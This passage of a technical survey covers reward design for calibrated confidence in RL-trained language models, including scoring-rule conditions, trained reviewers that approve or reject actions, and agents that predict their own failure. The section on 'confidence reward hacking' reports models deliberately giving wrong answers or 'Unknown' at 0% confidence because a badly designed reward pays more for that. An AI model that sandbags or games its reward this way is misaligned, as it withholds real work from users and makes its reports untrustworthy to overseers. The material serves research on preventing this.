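These are the same rewards as in RLCR, since 2p − p² equals 1 − (1 − p)². Without the rescaling, averaging the original marks over the same targets would give p for a right answer and p + ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, so the reward for a wrong answer would have no lower limit. Apart from a constant, this unscaled rule is the examination rule of Karlsson and Lunander.

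Wu and colleagues measured how much abstaining improves the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all targets. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, the logarithm of this ratio rose by 0.806 for their small model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If the logarithms are natural, the ratio more than doubled for the small model and grew by about a quarter for GPT-5. But each model is compared with itself, and a model that starts with more wrong answers has more to gain from abstaining, so the small model's larger improvement doesn't mean that it made fewer mistakes than GPT-5.

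On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions unlike its training problems, the small model was about as well calibrated as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer of them correctly.

### When a wrong answer earns more

Tan, Lin and colleagues use the term *confidence reward hacking* for when a model deliberately answers wrongly, or abstains where abstaining counts as wrong, because a low-confidence error earns more reward than its best attempt would (*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, 2026).

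They write f(c) for the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) for the reward for a wrong one. The pair can't be hacked if it meets three conditions:

1. The slopes of f and g satisfy f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c at every confidence.
2. That common value is never positive, so more confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one.
3. At confidence near zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

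The first two conditions are the familiar ones for a proper rule. (If the common value is always negative, the rule is strictly proper.) The third deals with hacking, and a short derivation explains why it is enough to check it at zero. A model with a chance c of being right that honestly says so expects

c × f(c) + (1 − c) × g(c).

As c rises, the expected score changes at the rate f(c) − g(c), because the first condition makes the other terms cancel. So a better chance of being right does not lower the expected score as long as f(c) is at least g(c). Since f never falls and g never rises as confidence grows, f(c) − g(c) is smallest at c = 0.

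The Brier score alone fails the third condition, since a right answer at zero confidence scores −1 and a wrong one scores 0. Adding one point for correctness makes both score 0. But if the Brier penalty is also doubled, the right answer scores −1 again. An honest answer with probability p of being right then has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better by saying something absurd with 0% confidence.

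Tan and colleagues trained three small open models to see whether this happens. The table shows the accuracy of one of them, Qwen 2.5 3B, after training with each of five rewards. The last three columns are for HotpotQA questions with some source paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Hackable? | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
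| Correctness only | no | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier | no | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | yes | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | yes | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | yes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on the easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on the hard ones. The theory predicts this, because a model gains from giving up only where its chance of success is low. By the end of training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

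Training on a reward that can be hacked doesn't always lead to hacking. On BigMath, the doubled penalty did almost no damage, even on hard problems that the model usually got wrong. Accuracy also stayed normal on all four datasets when Tan and colleagues multiplied the logarithmic part of the logarithmic reward by about 0.19. With that scaling, the third condition fails only for confidences below 1 in 203.

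Selective hacking can be hard to notice because overall accuracy may still rise if training improves the model's answers to easy questions while the model gives up on hard ones. Developers should therefore check accuracy separately for each level of difficulty.

### Rewards that favor caution or boldness

All strictly proper rewards have the same best report, but they deduct different amounts for missing it. Tan and colleagues place rewards on a spectrum by whether a model loses more from being slightly too confident or slightly too cautious. The next table shows these losses for a model with a 70% chance of being right.

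| Reward | Loss from stating 90% | Loss from stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A mild reward from the overconfident end | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| c if right, c + ln(1 − c) if wrong | 0.130 | 0.047 |

A model that always found the best report would say 70% under all three scores. Real training doesn't get that far, and the models mostly erred in the direction that lost them less. Models trained on correctness alone, which is at the far overconfident end of the range of scores, were the most overconfident, and overconfidence generally shrank towards the cautious end. The exception was Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, where many responses had the wrong format.

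A reward that gives a model no incentive to fail can still be hard to learn from. The last reward in the table can't be hacked, but Qwen 2.5 3B trained with it solved only 33.1% of the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53.1% when trained on correctness alone.

A reward from the cautious end of this spectrum penalizes overconfidence in any answer, so a reviewer trained on it would become more careful about its rejections as well as its approvals. The spectrum therefore isn't a way to penalize false approvals in particular.

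### Checking a reward that penalizes false approvals more

Tan and colleagues use one pair of rewards for all answers and don't distinguish between two kinds of error. Some steps in extending their conditions to unequal errors are inferences from their theorem, and no experiment has tested them.

The natural extension gives approvals one pair of rewards and rejections another. Each pair has to meet the first two conditions, or the reviewer will misstate its confidence in that verdict. Tripling the Brier penalty for a false approval does not meet them, because it changes only one of the two slopes.

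A fixed deduction works better. The reward is one point for a right verdict, minus the Brier score, as in RLCR, with a further 2 points taken off for any false approval. The deduction doesn't depend on confidence, so the slopes stay the same. It only lowers the reward for a false approval, so the third condition still holds.

The theorem doesn't cover the choice between two verdicts with different rewards, which needs its own check. If the reviewer believes with probability p that the action is acceptable, its honest reports have these expected rewards:

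approve: p² − 2(1 − p)

reject: (1 − p)².

The expected score for approving rises with p, the agent's belief that approval is correct, and the expected score for rejecting falls. They cross only once, at p = 0.75, which is the right threshold when a wrong approval is three times as bad as a wrong rejection. At p = 0.7, the expected score is −0.11 for approving and 0.09 for rejecting, so the best report is "reject, 30%".

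The cubic rule, which penalizes a fully confident false approval twice as much as a fully confident false rejection, needs larger rewards for correct verdicts. "Reject, 0%" implies that the action is certainly acceptable. If the action turns out to be unacceptable, the rejection was right but the cubic penalty is 2, while a wrong rejection with the same report has no penalty. A correct rejection must therefore earn at least 2 points to meet the third condition. By the same reasoning, a correct approval must earn at least 1. These minimum rewards put the approval threshold at 2/3, which is also the cubic rule's average threshold.

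The third condition is stricter than necessary if the reviewer only chooses between two verdicts, but it matters once the reviewer also has to name the rule that an action breaks.

### Training the answer and the confidence separately

Ma and colleagues argue that when a model is trained on a combined reward for accuracy and calibration, the change that most improves calibration conflicts with the change that most improves accuracy. Their proof assumes that the model's more confident responses are also more often right. An overconfident model can lower its average confidence by making those responses less likely, but this also makes right answers less likely.

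This seems to contradict Damani and colleagues, who proved that the combined reward is highest when the model is both accurate and honest. Both proofs can be right, because theirs is about the best final result and the other is about the steps toward it. The conflict also depends on how the model states its confidence. If it can lower the number it writes without changing its answer, it can improve its calibration without becoming less accurate.

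Ma and colleagues avoid the conflict by having the model write its answer first and its confidence afterwards. They train the answer only on the reward for correctness and the confidence only on the reward for calibration. They also score the confidence partly against the share of right answers among several attempts at the same problem, which is less noisy than a single result. On five mathematics benchmarks, this method matched the accuracy of ordinary training and beat RLCR by 4.3%. It lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128.

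Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, also reward the two parts separately, but their method only matched RLCR in accuracy and calibration. It is therefore uncertain whether separate rewards are better than a well-designed combined reward. Separation helps more when the combined reward is badly designed. Pavlenko and colleagues found that a logarithmic reward for confidence, one of the rewards that Tan and colleagues showed to be hackable, could markedly harm ordinary joint training. If calibration doesn't affect the answer's reward, the model no longer gains by making a deliberate mistake.

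Separate rewards for the verdict and the confidence would suit a reviewer for which one kind of error is worse than the other. The operator could train the verdict with a penalty of 3 for a false approval and 1 for a false rejection, and train the confidence with the plain Brier score. The unequal penalties would then not directly affect the stated probability. This too is an inference, and since one model writes both parts, training on the verdict could still affect the confidence indirectly.

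### Agents that learn to predict their own failure

An acting agent needs a different kind of confidence, because it has to predict the result of a task it hasn't finished. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state at every step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. After the attempt, a Brier reward scored each estimate against the final outcome.

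The main experiment used ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent does chores through text commands. Hathidara compared the untrained agent with four versions of the calibration reward.

| | Untrained | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 20.1% | 18.9% to 20.3% |
| ECE over all steps | 0.419 | 0.053 to 0.115 |
| Success among the 10% most confident early steps | 49.3% | 56.1% to 65.7% |
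| Success among the 25% most confident early steps | 36.3% | 41.5% to 44.6% |
| Success if the agent tries only the half of tasks it is surest about | 36.2% | 34.9% to 36.2% |

The third and fourth rows measure *selective execution*, in which an operator lets the agent continue only when its confidence is high. Training made the agent's highest early confidences better predictors of success. It didn't help an operator who only wants to drop the less promising half of the tasks, because the untrained agent could already sort them just as well.

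The fall in ECE is less impressive than it looks because, as Hathidara points out, an agent could remove most of this error by learning to report low confidence every time. Failed attempts run longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, while the untrained agent's average confidence was 47.5%.

The agent mainly learned to predict which tasks it would fail. When it tried the same task several times, training didn't clearly improve its ability to tell a successful attempt from a failing one. In a second experiment, with text adventure games, that ability did improve in the first few steps. Recognizing a hopeless task early is useful for a permission system, but an operator also wants to know when an agent has gone wrong on a task it can usually do.

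Hathidara also compared six forms of the confidence reward on recorded attempts at online shopping. All six, including one that isn't proper, ranked steps about equally well. The measure depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can't show whether the model reported them honestly.

During this training, the agent's stated confidence never decided whether it could act, so it had no reason to inflate its reports. The results come from one training run per reward version. Even after training, the agent was overconfident in the group of steps where it was most confident.

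### How close the evidence comes to a trained reviewer

Content moderation is the nearest match to approving and rejecting actions. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models to label prompts "Safe" or "Unsafe", with the same reward for a correct "Safe" as for a correct "Unsafe". They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the word it chose, instead of asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

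Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the largest model's accuracy from 81.8% to 88.8%, but its ECE was 0.107 afterward and most of its confidences were close to 1. The model reasons before it answers, so its reasoning has already determined the verdict word by the time it writes it. Training directly on the correct labels, without reasoning, gave almost the same accuracy (88.1%) and an ECE of 0.039. Yaldiz and colleagues then adjusted the probability of the verdict word during reinforcement learning, which lowered the ECE by up to 9 percentage points across their tests and maintained accuracy.

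Two other projects train a model to check answers. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a verifier that reads two solutions to a problem and rates each from 0 to 10. Its reward is a logarithmic score of those ratings, so it learns to express doubt, but both kinds of error count equally. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model both to solve problems and to check its own solutions. Without an answer key, the method relies largely on the model's own majority answers, so the labels are uncertain. The paper defines confidence as the share of attempts that agree on an answer, not as a probability that the model states.

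There appears to be no published experiment that trains a reviewer to state its confidence under unequal penalties for false approvals and false rejections.
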